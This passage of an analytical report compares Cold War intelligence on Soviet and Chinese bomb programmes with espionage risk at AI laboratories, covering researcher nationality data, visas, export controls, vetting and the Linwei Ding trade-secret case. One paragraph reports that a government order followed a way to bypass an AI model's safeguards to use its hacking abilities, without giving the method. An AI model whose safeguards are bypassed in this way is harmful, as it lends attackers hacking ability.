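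In their June 1947 report, the analysts wrote that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but that known Soviet uranium could not support them. At 60 tons a month, the estimated reserves would have run out in less than four years. The analysts trusted prewar geology over a source inside the factory. The Soviets were already mining deposits in the Urals that Western analysts did not know about.

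Lowenhaupt blamed hubris. Steury suggests that scientists used to hard data distrusted secret sources, and that the office was busy with other things, since none of its roughly 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb. Other information was misleading. In his *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* of July 1948, CIA director Roscoe Hillenkoetter told President Truman that the highest Soviet authority had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress the summer before. Even if that was true, it was weak evidence of how far the programme had got.

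The July 1949 estimate, available at the National Security Archive, took account of a suspected plutonium extraction plant but noted that the Soviets might have built it before they had anything to extract, as the Americans had done during the war. Washington knew the building's likely purpose but not whether it was in use.

The office also did not believe that spying on the Manhattan Project had helped the Soviets, and it held this view into 1950. At a congressional hearing in October 1949, Senator Edwin Johnson asked how they could have stumbled on the best method without help. Hillenkoetter cited the high quality of Soviet science. A few months later, Britain arrested Fuchs for passing atomic secrets to the Soviets.

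Hillenkoetter told the same hearing that the CIA had been wrong by only "a few months", which is true of the earliest date in its estimate but not of the date it considered most probable. Washington had expected its lead to last about eight years, but it lasted four.

### A filter over the Pacific

The United States found out about the test because it had been looking for one, even though its analysts did not expect it. In September 1947 General Dwight Eisenhower, then Army chief of staff, assigned the air force to detect foreign atomic explosions. According to Lowenhaupt, early work tracing German scientists in the Soviet Union helped encourage the air force to start its watch. An interim detection network was operating routinely by the spring of 1949.

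A nuclear explosion in the open air produces radioactive fragments of split atoms, and the wind can carry them for thousands of miles. On 3 September 1949, five days after the Soviet test, an American weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska with filters to catch such particles. Technicians on the ground ran a Geiger counter over the filters and found radioactivity. This was the detection network's 112th alert, and the first 111 had natural causes.

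Further flights collected more air, and the navy tested rainwater from Alaska and Washington. The Americans warned the British that the cloud would pass north of Scotland. Britain had its own sampling flights, but the next was not due until 14 September and might have missed the cloud.

Different isotopes decay at different rates, so their proportions in the debris showed when the explosion had happened. The mixture also depended on what had exploded. Los Alamos and Tracerlab, a private laboratory, analysed samples independently. The air force concluded that the Soviets had tested a plutonium bomb surrounded by uranium between 27 and 30 August. According to Burr's *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test* (2019), Hillenkoetter gave Truman a cautious report of abnormal radioactivity over the North Pacific on 9 September. Truman announced the explosion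 on 23 September.

Stalin's government had meant to keep the test secret so as not to spur the Americans on, but they detected it with a system that Moscow did not know they had. Moscow later learned how the system worked from its spies in the British Embassy.

American analysts could learn very little from the debris about how many bombs the Soviets would build. They had underestimated Soviet progress before the test, and afterwards they overestimated it. In October 1949 the air force estimated that Soviet bombers could already deliver atomic weapons to the northwestern United States and return home. But according to Burr, the Soviets had only a handful of deliverable weapons by the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953.

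### How well Moscow hid its programme

The Bitterfeld reports, which came from inside the Soviet zone, were among many leaks in the Soviet programme's first two years, so the missed forecast is weak evidence that a closed society will always hide its work better than an open one. Lowenhaupt writes that Soviet security was at first "well below its subsequent standards". By February 1946 American agents in eastern Germany had reported which stretch of the Black Sea coast several leading German scientists had gone to. The Soviets also flew a physicist, Adolf Krebs, to Moscow for a job interview and told him about uranium production at Elektrostal, and he promptly crossed to the West after they let him return to Germany.

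Four such German scientists had defected by early 1947, and the Soviets then tightened the rules. They told no more East Germans about the work, and every letter from the scientists carried the same Moscow post-box number. Even so, one group's censored letters home described the weather so often that British analysts could work out where it was. In 1951, two years after the first Soviet bomb test, they compared the descriptions with Soviet weather charts, added a colleague's account of a train journey, and placed the group within 20 miles of Kyshtym in the Urals. The reactor that had made plutonium for that first bomb was in the same area.

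Kurchatov's laboratory is a less convincing example of lax secrecy than the treatment of the Germans. It was in Moscow, where many more people could get near it than at the closed sites the programme built later. But according to Scientific Russia, official documents listed the laboratory as an "assembly shop" and referred to its uranium as "silicon".

In the summer of 1947, a Soviet chemist whom the CIA nicknamed Gong visited a secret Moscow laboratory and talked to its deputy director, Isaac Kikoin. Gong had a professional reason to be there, since he was working on porous metal membranes for separating uranium isotopes. He called the place Special Laboratory No. 3, but Kikoin was one of Kurchatov's deputies, so it may have been Kurchatov's Laboratory No. 2, which housed the first Soviet reactor. The CIA learned of the visit only when Gong defected in 1949.

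His defection also revealed that some published research was relevant to uranium. In Soviet journals in 1947 and 1948, his former boss had described the method of making the membranes as a way to prepare "skeleton catalysts", so Western readers had no reason to connect it with uranium until Gong told them.

The programme's later secrecy was much more thorough, and it was expensive. The physicist Oleg Bukharin, in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, describes ten closed cities that appeared on no map, where guards controlled entry and censors read the mail. In November 1945 Kurchatov asked Beria to move the planned plutonium complex to a lake, because cooling towers at the original site would give off clouds of steam that could reveal it. Outsiders could photograph the complex only from above, and no foreign plane flew over it until Gary Powers's U-2, an American high-altitude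 spy plane, in May 1960 (Bukharin gives 1961).

### Lop Nor, 1964

By the early 1960s the Americans could photograph China from satellites and from U-2s flown by pilots from Taiwan, according to Burr and Richelson (2001), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*. The Soviet Union had helped China's nuclear programme in the 1950s but cut off its aid as the two countries fell out. American analysts knew that China was continuing alone, but they could not agree on when it would test a bomb.

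In August 1964 new photographs of Lop Nor, in the Xinjiang desert, showed a 325-foot tower, bunkers under construction nearby and part of a circular track almost four miles across. Analysts were now convinced that this was a nuclear test site that could be ready in about two months. But the CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964), a Special National Intelligence Estimate of 26 August, concluded that a test would probably not take place before the end of the year.

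The analysts' doubts were about the fuel, which they expected to be plutonium. The only production reactor they had identified in China was a small one at Baotou. They thought it had started up in late 1963 or early 1964 and that China would need at least 18 months from then to prepare a device, so the earliest one could be ready was mid-1965. Their photographs did not cover every suitable site, so a second reactor was possible, but they thought it unlikely.

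The analysts admitted that it was "incongruous" to prepare a test site so far ahead of the bomb. They explained this by noting that other Chinese weapons projects had advanced unevenly, and that a remote site with poor transport might need a long lead time. Both explanations were reasonable, but they allowed the analysts to keep a weak inference about plutonium despite strong evidence about the site.

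On 11 September the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told an American diplomat that China could test at almost any time. CIA analysts replied that the weight of their evidence still pointed to a date after 1964 (Burr 2014, *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*). But the State Department's China expert, Alan Whiting, was confident that a test was near, and on 29 September Secretary of State Dean Rusk said publicly that one might come soon.

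The CIA abandoned its August judgment on 15 October, the day before China exploded its bomb. *Estimated Imminence of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Chamberlain, 1964), a memorandum by the agency's assistant director for scientific intelligence, reported that preparations at Lop Nor were essentially complete. The CIA had also looked again at Baotou and found that the reactor had enough electric power to run by March 1963, so it might have started earlier than analysts had assumed. The memorandum concluded that a test could come at any time and should come within six to eight months.

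The White House's *Statement by the President on Chinese Communist Detonation of Nuclear Devices* (1964) said the test was no surprise, which was fair after Rusk's announcement. But the debris unexpectedly showed that the bomb had used uranium-235, not plutonium. Chamberlain's memorandum had ruled this out the day before the test, on the ground that the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou was only partly complete. The CIA had corrected its estimate of the test date by revising its view of a different plant, which had not supplied the bomb's uranium.

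### What the photographs left out

American analysts had known about the building at Lanzhou for years. In 1963 they judged it too small to make the uranium for a test device, and even after the explosion they did not believe it had been running long enough. They could not see how the Chinese had arranged the machinery inside or how much uranium it had produced. For several weeks they looked for another source, but found it hard to imagine that Moscow had supplied the material. On 24 November the Defense Intelligence Agency concluded that the uranium had come from Lanzhou.

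Photographs had revealed the test site, but air samples could reveal the type of bomb only after it had exploded. Washington had no comparable way to learn about designs still in development or how much bomb material was in store. Even inside the Soviet programme, very few people knew the size of the stockpile. The plutonium plant's chief engineer recalled that only its director knew the production plans. A new way of training an AI model would be even harder to detect from above, since it needs no special building and a data centre looks much the same from outside whatever it is computing.

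These gaps mattered because Washington was considering an attack. President Kennedy's concern about a nuclear China had led officials to study preventive military action. In April 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued against it, partly because the intelligence was poor. He warned that even a "successful" raid might miss important plants, and that China could test a bomb within a few years anyway. The August estimate would have been a bad guide to targets. It treated Baotou as China's only known working source of bomb material, and a raid there would not have affected the uranium in the bomb that China exploded seven weeks later.

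## Chinese-born researchers in American AI laboratories

China can follow American AI research more closely than the United States could follow China's nuclear program in 1964, when American analysts had to work out from photographs where its uranium came from. About a third of the leading AI researchers at American institutions took their first degree in China, and many of them still have family and former classmates there. American AI owes much of its strength to these researchers, but Chinese intelligence also has more people to approach than it would in a laboratory without such ties.

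### Counting researchers at a conference

AI companies don't publish the nationalities of their staff, as Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* points out, so the usual estimates rely on who publishes at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). It is the largest AI conference and accepts a fifth to a quarter of submitted papers. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), from the now-closed think tank MacroPolo, treats NeurIPS authors as roughly the top 20% of the field and counts them as coming from the country where they earned their first degree. It samples the 2019 and 2022 conferences. The Economist applied the same method to 600 random papers from the December 2025 conference, with almost 4,000 authors.

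The table also uses shares from MacroPolo's data that appear in Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, and in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All authors: first degree in China | 29% | 47% | about 50% |
| Authors at US institutions: first degree in China | 27% | 38% | about 35% |
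| Authors at US institutions: first degree in the US | 31% | 37% | about 35% |
| Authors with a Chinese first degree: stayed in China | about a third | 58% | 68% |

The second row measures American dependence on Chinese talent. It rose sharply between 2019 and 2022 and has since levelled off. The latest figure is three points lower, but the two figures come from separate samples, so the difference is poor evidence of a fall. China now trains half the authors at the conference, but far more of them stay in China than before.

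The country where a researcher took a first degree is a rough guide to origin and does not show citizenship. The method counts as Chinese a researcher who graduated in Beijing, left in 1995 and has been an American citizen for twenty years, but leaves out one who grew up in Shanghai and took her first degree in Toronto.

The conference is also an imperfect guide to researchers at the most secretive companies, which publish the least. The Economist looked at 483 people OpenAI credited for its GPT-5 model and found that 15%, or about 72, had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. That list includes marketing, design and management staff, so the share among researchers may well be higher. A leaked list of researchers at Meta's "superintelligence lab" described half of them as coming from China.

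### Who stays and who goes back

MacroPolo's sample for 2019 had 675 researchers, 100 of whom had earned their first degree in China and were at American institutions. In 2025, Sheehan and Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace looked up where those 100 were. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three had moved to other countries. Of the 87 still at American institutions, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers.

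Because the sample was only 100 people, the true figure could plausibly be between 79% and 92%. That is still high, and similar to an older estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that 91% of Chinese students who earned American doctorates in AI were still in the United States five years later. The people in the Carnegie sample stayed through a pandemic, a trade war and a federal campaign against Chinese espionage.

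The Economist, however, reports that 12% of Chinese authors with foreign graduate degrees had returned to China in 2019 and 28% in 2025. This doesn't contradict the Carnegie result, because the degrees could come from any foreign country and the 2025 sample includes younger people who had not settled anywhere by 2019. The method probably also exaggerates returns. A researcher who joins a secretive American laboratory may stop publishing and drop out of the sample, whereas one who takes a post at a Chinese university needs conference papers for promotion.

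Most of the people who built DeepSeek's models had little or no American training. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research publications, to trace the careers of the 223 researchers named on the company's first five papers. They found affiliations for 201. Of these, 111 had never studied or worked outside China, and 49 had spent time at an American institution, 31 of them for only a year. A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution covers seven papers and 356 researchers. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 had spent their whole careers in China and 80 had some American affiliation. Most of those 80 were in China by the time of the update.

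That last finding is weak evidence of how many Chinese researchers leave the United States, because the study started from people who wrote papers for a Chinese company. It would miss someone who went from Tsinghua to Stanford and then stayed at Google. Some of the career records are probably wrong as well. OpenAlex placed one of DeepSeek's authors at Boston Children's Hospital in 2025, apparently because it confused two people with the same name.

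The sources also differ on DeepSeek's core team. According to The Economist, none of the core contributors to R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek released in January 2025, had a foreign degree. In the Hoover data, only ten of the 31 people who worked on every paper had purely Chinese careers. Both claims could be true, because the two groups are not identical and a short visit abroad produces an affiliation without a degree. Either way, more than half the authors with known careers had never worked or studied outside China, so no American hiring rule could have kept them from DeepSeek.

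Even a few returnees can matter a great deal. Of Carnegie's ten returnees, two started companies, two took senior jobs at large technology firms, and five became professors at leading Chinese universities. They took home research skill and contacts. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. His best-known American work was in published papers, so his career is an example of tacit knowledge transfer, with no sign that he took secrets.

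### Visas in late 2026

A typical Chinese researcher in an American laboratory arrived on a student visa, so visa rules affect whom laboratories can hire in five years. For decades the government admitted foreign students for "duration of status", meaning as long as they kept to the terms of their course. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security replaced this with a four-year limit, after which a student would have to apply for more time. Chen (2026), in *China hints at retaliation after US tightens student and journalist visa rules*, describes the concern among Chinese students already in the country.

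A federal court suspended the rule on 14 September, the day before it was due to take effect, according to National Law Review's *Federal Court Postpones Changes to F and J Admission Dates*. 中国侨网's *特朗普拟限缩国际学生与记者签证期限 联邦法官裁定驳回* (2026) reports that Judge Dennis Saylor struck it down on 16 November. He objected that it would prevent students from staying long enough to complete a doctorate and from changing their field. The government had already appealed against his September order. For now, Chinese doctoral students may stay until they finish their degrees.

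Entering the United States to study has become harder. Mint's *US visa interview pause hits Indian and Chinese students* describes a halt in visa interviews from the end of August 2026 that led some Chinese students to put off their studies for a year. New foreign enrolment fell by about 15% that autumn, according to The Straits Times' *US colleges see further declines in international student enrolment* (2026). In 2025–26, the number of foreign master's students fell by 22% while the number of foreign doctoral students rose by 3%, according to UA.News' *Number of new international students in the US falls by 18%*. AI laboratories recruit many of their researchers from doctoral programmes, so the overall decline exaggerates what they had lost by then. The figures for both years cover all nationalities and subjects.

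After graduating, foreign students can work temporarily under Optional Practical Training, which had 335,785 participants in 2025–26, 14% more than a year earlier. To stay longer, most need an employer to sponsor them for a work visa, usually the H-1B, and Congress limits how many new H-1Bs companies can obtain each year. Separate laws govern what a researcher on a visa may see at work.

### When showing a colleague a file is an export

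Under the Commerce Department's export regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country of nationality, known as a "deemed export". If a company needs a licence to send a chip design to Shanghai, it also needs one to show the design to a Chinese engineer in San Francisco. American citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons, wherever they were born. The regulations do not cover published research.

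Defence contractors, chip makers and universities have worked under this rule for decades. They usually write a technology control plan, which sets out who may see what and how they will screen staff, protect premises and computers, and check their own compliance. Some licence exceptions cover citizens of partner countries, but no comparable one covers Chinese citizens. The employer must apply for a licence for each person, with a résumé, and keep that employee away from the controlled work until the government decides. The State Department's separate rules on weapons are stricter, with a policy of refusing licences for Chinese citizens.

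The reach of these rules inside AI laboratories is unsettled. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* calls it novel to treat access to a model as an export. A second letter, on 26 June, exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and on 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models.

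According to press reports, the government issued the order because of a way to bypass the models' safeguards and use their hacking abilities, so Chinese employees were apparently not the reason. But the order showed that the government could cut off a laboratory's foreign researchers from their own product overnight. Just Security reported that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from frontier models altogether, but dropped the idea from an executive order in June after companies objected.

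The specific export control on the weights of advanced models has since been removed by a regulation that took effect on 19 November 2026, although the same regulation tightened controls on chips and on remote use of them, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The department can still send a company another letter. Just Security also argues that a model's answer can be controlled technology, for instance when an employee tests whether an unreleased model will give instructions for a chemical weapon. If so, a company may export controlled technology merely by letting a foreign employee run the test, and it may not know in advance what the model will produce.

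### How much the companies know about their staff

Classified defence work is normally open only to American citizens. Government investigators check each applicant's finances, foreign relatives, travel and past conduct. They investigate more thoroughly for jobs in which a person could do more damage, and they keep checking after granting a clearance. Employees of AI companies do not undergo comparable checks unless they also work on classified contracts. Their employers decide what to check and have no access to intelligence files.

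Voice of America's *Silicon Valley steps up screening on Chinese employees to counter espionage* reported in 2024 that leading technology firms were screening staff and applicants more closely. OpenAI tightened its vetting and limited access to sensitive information in 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* also reports fingerprint scans and research areas cut off from the internet. Press accounts like these show what a company wants to prevent, but they don't establish whether its screening would catch a trained agent.

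Under California law, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate an applicant's background must tell the applicant what the inquiry covers, get written consent and offer a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that this can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment should not be shared with the person it describes. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to work with willing AI companies on security, with help on vetting as one option. When helping with vetting, the government could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation.

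In April 2026 two Republican senators, Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley, wrote to nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They asked how many Chinese nationals each employed, how many of these had privileged access to model weights, and which jobs, if any, were closed to them (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026). The senators set a deadline of 26 May, but Just Security said after the June order that company-level figures were still not public. Outsiders therefore lack the numbers that matter most. They know roughly how many conference authors went to university in China, but not how many Chinese citizens can copy a frontier model's weights.

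### Jacob Coxon's 90%

Jacob Coxon spent three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing both companies of racing irresponsibly towards AI that can improve itself. Soon afterwards, he said on the PBD Podcast that he was "90% sure" China already had spies inside both companies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*.

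Coxon offered no evidence and named no suspects, and he said that he did not want a witch hunt. He knew from his job what could be stolen, but the job gave him no special knowledge of who was stealing it. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, called the claim very irresponsible, as 世界新聞網's *Anthropic前研究員警告：中國在美國兩大AI巨頭安插間諜* reports. Coxon said that colleagues discussed the subject, sometimes as a joke, according to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar “90% seguro* (2026). Those discussions show what people at the companies suspect, but they may be no better placed than anyone else to know. He also said that the companies do not check their employees' backgrounds, which is hard to reconcile with the reports about OpenAI unless he meant checks as thorough as those for a clearance.

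His belief may still be true, and it would imply less about his colleagues than it seems to. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, and each has the same independent chance *p* of working for a foreign service. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>1000</sup>, which reaches 90% when *p* is 0.23%, or about one in 430. Someone could therefore be 90% sure that the company had a spy while expecting only two or three among its 1,000 employees.

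Suppose also that 150 of those employees (15%) had a Chinese degree, the share The Economist found among GPT-5's contributors, and that every spy was one of them. More than 98% of the 150 would still be innocent. The numbers are invented, apart from the 15%, and real agents do not turn up independently of one another. But the example shows why suspecting that a company has a spy gives little reason to suspect any one person in it.

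The share of researchers who were born in China is evidence of exposure to pressure from the Chinese government, but it doesn't show how many people China's Ministry of State Security has approached or how many have agreed to cooperate. The senators' letter cites an April 2025 report that the ministry targets ethnic Chinese as a matter of policy and that Chinese officials pressure people abroad who work on frontier AI. Those with relatives or money in China are easier to threaten. An employee who is threatened is first of all a victim, and whether she reports the threat may depend on whether she expects her employer to help her or fire her.

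### Qian Xuesen, 1950–1955

The United States has tried before to keep a Chinese scientist away from secret work. Qian Xuesen came from China in 1935 to study aeronautics, became a leading rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology and helped found its Jet Propulsion Laboratory. He had a security clearance during the Second World War, and in 1945 the American military sent him to Germany to question captured rocket engineers. In 1949 he applied for American citizenship.

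The US government withdrew Qian Xuesen's security clearance in June 1950 because the FBI believed he had belonged to a communist group in Pasadena in the 1930s. He denied it, and the government never charged him with spying. He could no longer do much of his work, so he prepared to return to China. Customs officers then seized his papers, and immigration officers detained him for about two weeks. The government ordered his deportation as a communist but kept him in the country for five years so that his knowledge would go out of date. It let him leave in 1955, during talks with Beijing about Americans held in China.

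The following year he took charge of China's new missile research academy. In October 1966 China launched a nuclear-armed missile and exploded the warhead over its own desert.

The Soviet Union also supplied China with missiles, drawings and advisers in the late 1950s, so China would probably have had missiles without Qian, though later. The five years of waiting may well have made his American secrets stale, but they did little to reduce his ability to train engineers and organise a large programme, which was what China needed from him. In the effective-lead formula, the United States increased D, the delay before the secrets arrived, by holding him to protect them. It then sent China an engineer who could shorten both A, the time needed to use the secrets, and R, the time China would need without them.

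### The China Initiative, 2018–2022

The Justice Department set up the China Initiative in 2018, originally to counter economic espionage, according to *China in Transition*, published by the Japanese research institute RIETI. Prosecutors soon also pursued university scientists who had failed to tell American funding agencies about Chinese posts or grants. Failing to disclose a grant can be an offence, but it is legally distinct from stealing secrets.

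The department never published a full list of the cases, so MIT Technology Review compiled one in December 2021 and counted 77. Only about a quarter of them included a charge of economic espionage or trade-secret theft. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Prosecutors had convicted about a quarter of all defendants, but that share understates their record because many of the others were abroad and their cases were still open.

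The Justice Department's cases against academics under the China Initiative went badly. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee, and prosecutors dropped the charges against Gang Chen of MIT a year after arresting him. A jury did convict Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who is not of Chinese descent, of lying about his Chinese ties. The department ended the programme in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge, said he had found no bias in the department's decisions but that the programme had fed a harmful perception of bias.

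Many Chinese scientists saw it that way. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey in which 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese reported feeling racially profiled by the government. In *Caught in the Crossfire*, Xie and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities around the time the programme ended and found that 61% had thought about leaving the country.

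It is much harder to say how many did leave because of it. *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US*, in Times Higher Education, describes a Stanford study in which the number of ethnically Chinese scientists moving from overseas to China rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. But these figures cover all fields and all foreign countries, start 14 years before the Initiative, and coincide with enormous growth in Chinese science. The pandemic also fell in the middle of the Initiative.

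For AI, the Carnegie sample is the better evidence, and only ten of its 100 researchers had gone to China by 2025. At least among established researchers, the Initiative frightened far more people than it drove out. It may have had more effect on students choosing where to go. The share of Chinese-educated authors who stayed in China rose from about a third in 2019 to 58% in 2022, although better universities and jobs in China would also have raised it.

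### Nationality, access or conduct

Coxon wants AI companies to check staff more thoroughly and cites the hiring restrictions on companies such as SpaceX as a model. He said a ban on Chinese citizens would be a little sad, because they are his friends, but he thought it would probably happen. Banks and Grassley did not call for a ban, although their question about closed jobs implies that some jobs perhaps should be closed. They cite the conviction of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, for stealing AI secrets. One argument for restricting access is that even a loyal employee is a risk, because a company cannot protect her parents in Wuhan from the police. On this view, it is kinder as well as safer never to give her access.

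That is a serious argument, but screening researchers by nationality is a poor way to act on it. A Chinese-born researcher who has become an American citizen may still have parents in Wuhan, and a rule based on citizenship would let her through. It would also let through an American who needs money or who, like several of the atomic spies, sympathises with a foreign government.

Opponents of exclusion argue that it would drive researchers to China. Sheehan and Zhuang call America's talent pool one of its strongest long-term advantages and want more certainty about visas. Just Security warns that barring foreign staff from frontier models would push the best researchers towards foreign competitors. The usual example is Qian, and researchers who leave now have more options than he did in 1955. A dismissed researcher could move to a Chinese company that trains frontier models, and China's Qiming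 Plan offers returning scientists more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000) a year, research grants and help with housing.

A ban could also speed up the leak it was meant to stop. A researcher who might never have passed on anything could lose her job, join a rival in Beijing and take years of tacit knowledge with her at once. The United States would also lose her future work. The formula for the effective lead omits this loss because it starts on the day the leader has the capability, and a laboratory that has lost much of its staff may reach that day later.

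How many would go to China is uncertain. The Carnegie evidence suggests that most Chinese researchers in America prefer to stay despite considerable pressure, and some would find other work in the country. But none of the 100 worked under a general ban, so their choices are weak evidence of what people would do under one. A narrow rule that closed a few dozen jobs would probably do little harm, but a rule that closed access to unreleased models would make it impossible for many researchers to do their work.

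Just Security proposes vetting employees according to their access. Most would need only a check of their immigration status and of government lists. Those who use unreleased models or run weapons-related tests would face questions about their foreign contacts. The few who could move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would undergo something close to a clearance investigation, with continued checks afterwards. The company would also log employees' prompts to its internal models and the models' responses. The weapons rules would probably still exclude Chinese citizens from certain tests, but not from the models in general.

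This is the most sensible of the proposals, though it is less neutral about national origin than it sounds. Under the weapons regulations, which Just Security uses as one of its models, employers must look for regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their nationals, and business or financial ties there. A Chinese researcher who flies home each New Year and sends money to her mother meets several of these criteria without having done anything wrong. If reviewers refuse everyone with such ties, the scheme will differ little from a ban based on nationality.

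Graded access also protects weights better than insights. Very few people need to be able to copy the weights, so a company can investigate all of them closely. Far more people, possibly a large part of the technical staff, need to know a new training method. Judging by the conference figures, perhaps a third of them took their first degree in China.

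## The Google insider case: United States v. Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, spent almost a year copying confidential documents about the company's AI supercomputers, and during that time began working with a Chinese start-up. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage, but in August the judge overturned the espionage convictions. The case shows that an insider with ordinary access can remove a large amount of material, and how hard it is to prove that he did so for a government.

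### Eleven months of copying

Ding came to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and joined Google in 2019. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, he became a permanent resident in 2021, so the export rules on showing controlled technology to foreign staff no longer covered him when he began copying files.

Ding wrote software that helped graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most companies use for AI, run efficiently in Google's data centres. Google let him read confidential design documents because his job required it. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), a revised and longer set of charges, he copied material from these documents into the Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. This method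 helped him avoid immediate detection.

The count of stolen files rose as the case went on. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) put it at more than 500, and the 2025 version at more than 1,000. The final figure was 1,255 documents, totaling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The trade-secret charges concerned 105 of these documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*. Those 105 documents probably make up the "more than two thousand pages" of trade secrets that prosecutors usually cite.

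In June 2022, about three weeks after the first upload, Ding received emails about an offer to become chief technology officer of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology for about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. Rongshu was an early-stage company that planned to make software to speed up AI work on GPUs. He went to China that October, stayed almost five months and helped Rongshu look for investors. By the end of May 2023 he had also founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which proposed to build software for managing AI supercomputers. He did not tell Google about his involvement with either company.

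### How Google found out

Google logged its employees' file transfers, compared where they logged in with where they scanned their badges, and limited network access for staff travelling in China. It still did not detect Ding's uploads while he was making them.

On 2 December 2023 Ding uploaded more files, this time from China, and Google noticed. He told an investigator that he had wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google did not yet know about the earlier files. Within a week he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January. He also downloaded the trade secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

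Ding resigned on 26 December. About three days later, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. The company cut off his access, searched his past network activity and found the uploads. Camera footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days when Ding was in China. The FBI searched his home on 6 January, the day before he was due to fly.

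The Standard's *Ex-Googler charged by US with espionage to boost AI in China* reports that, according to a Google spokesperson, the company acted quickly after discovering the problem. Google did act quickly in the last week or so, but 19 months had passed since the first upload. It already had the records that exposed Ding and searched them thoroughly only after it heard about his second job.

### What the documents could help someone build

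Training a large model can take thousands of chips, each doing part of the calculation. The chips constantly exchange results, and a slow connection can leave expensive chips idle. Ding's documents described how Google makes the chips work as one machine. They covered both GPUs and tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI chips Google designs itself.

| What the documents covered | What a recipient could learn | What the recipient would still need |
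|---|---|---|
| TPU chips and systems | How Google's chips calculate, use memory and communicate | Chip designers and a factory able to make advanced chips |
| TPU software | How to divide work among thousands of such chips | Comparable chips, and programmers to write the code |
| GPU machines and their software | How to build and manage a large GPU system | The GPUs, which Google bought from another company |
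| Google's network card and its software | How to move data quickly between machines | The card's special chip, and engineers to adapt the design |

The charges covered no model weights or training methods. The documents therefore would not have let anyone run Gemini, Google's main family of models, and a recipient could have used them to build a better supercomputer without learning how Google trained its models.

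Ding's plan for Zhisuan matched the contents of the Google documents. In November 2023 he circulated a Zhisuan document that described the company's experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and followed this with the words "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". The pitch was optimistic, because the start-up would also have needed thousands of chips and the United States was restricting sales of advanced ones to China. The documents would have been more useful to a large Chinese company that already had the chips and the engineers.

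It is uncertain whether anyone else in China ever saw the files. Ding's lawyers argued that he had never disclosed the secrets, and the law did not require prosecutors to prove that he had. The FBI's search may have stopped him from taking his computer to Beijing, but the files had been in an online account since 2022, and he had spent months in China since then. If he did keep them to himself, the theft did not shorten Google's effective lead.

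### Stealing for a company or for a government

Ding was charged with two kinds of offence under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. To convict him of theft, prosecutors had to prove that he meant to benefit someone other than Google economically and that he intended or knew that the theft would harm Google. To convict him of economic espionage, they had to prove that he intended or knew that it would benefit the Chinese state. The maximum sentence is 10 years for each count of theft and 15 for each count of espionage.

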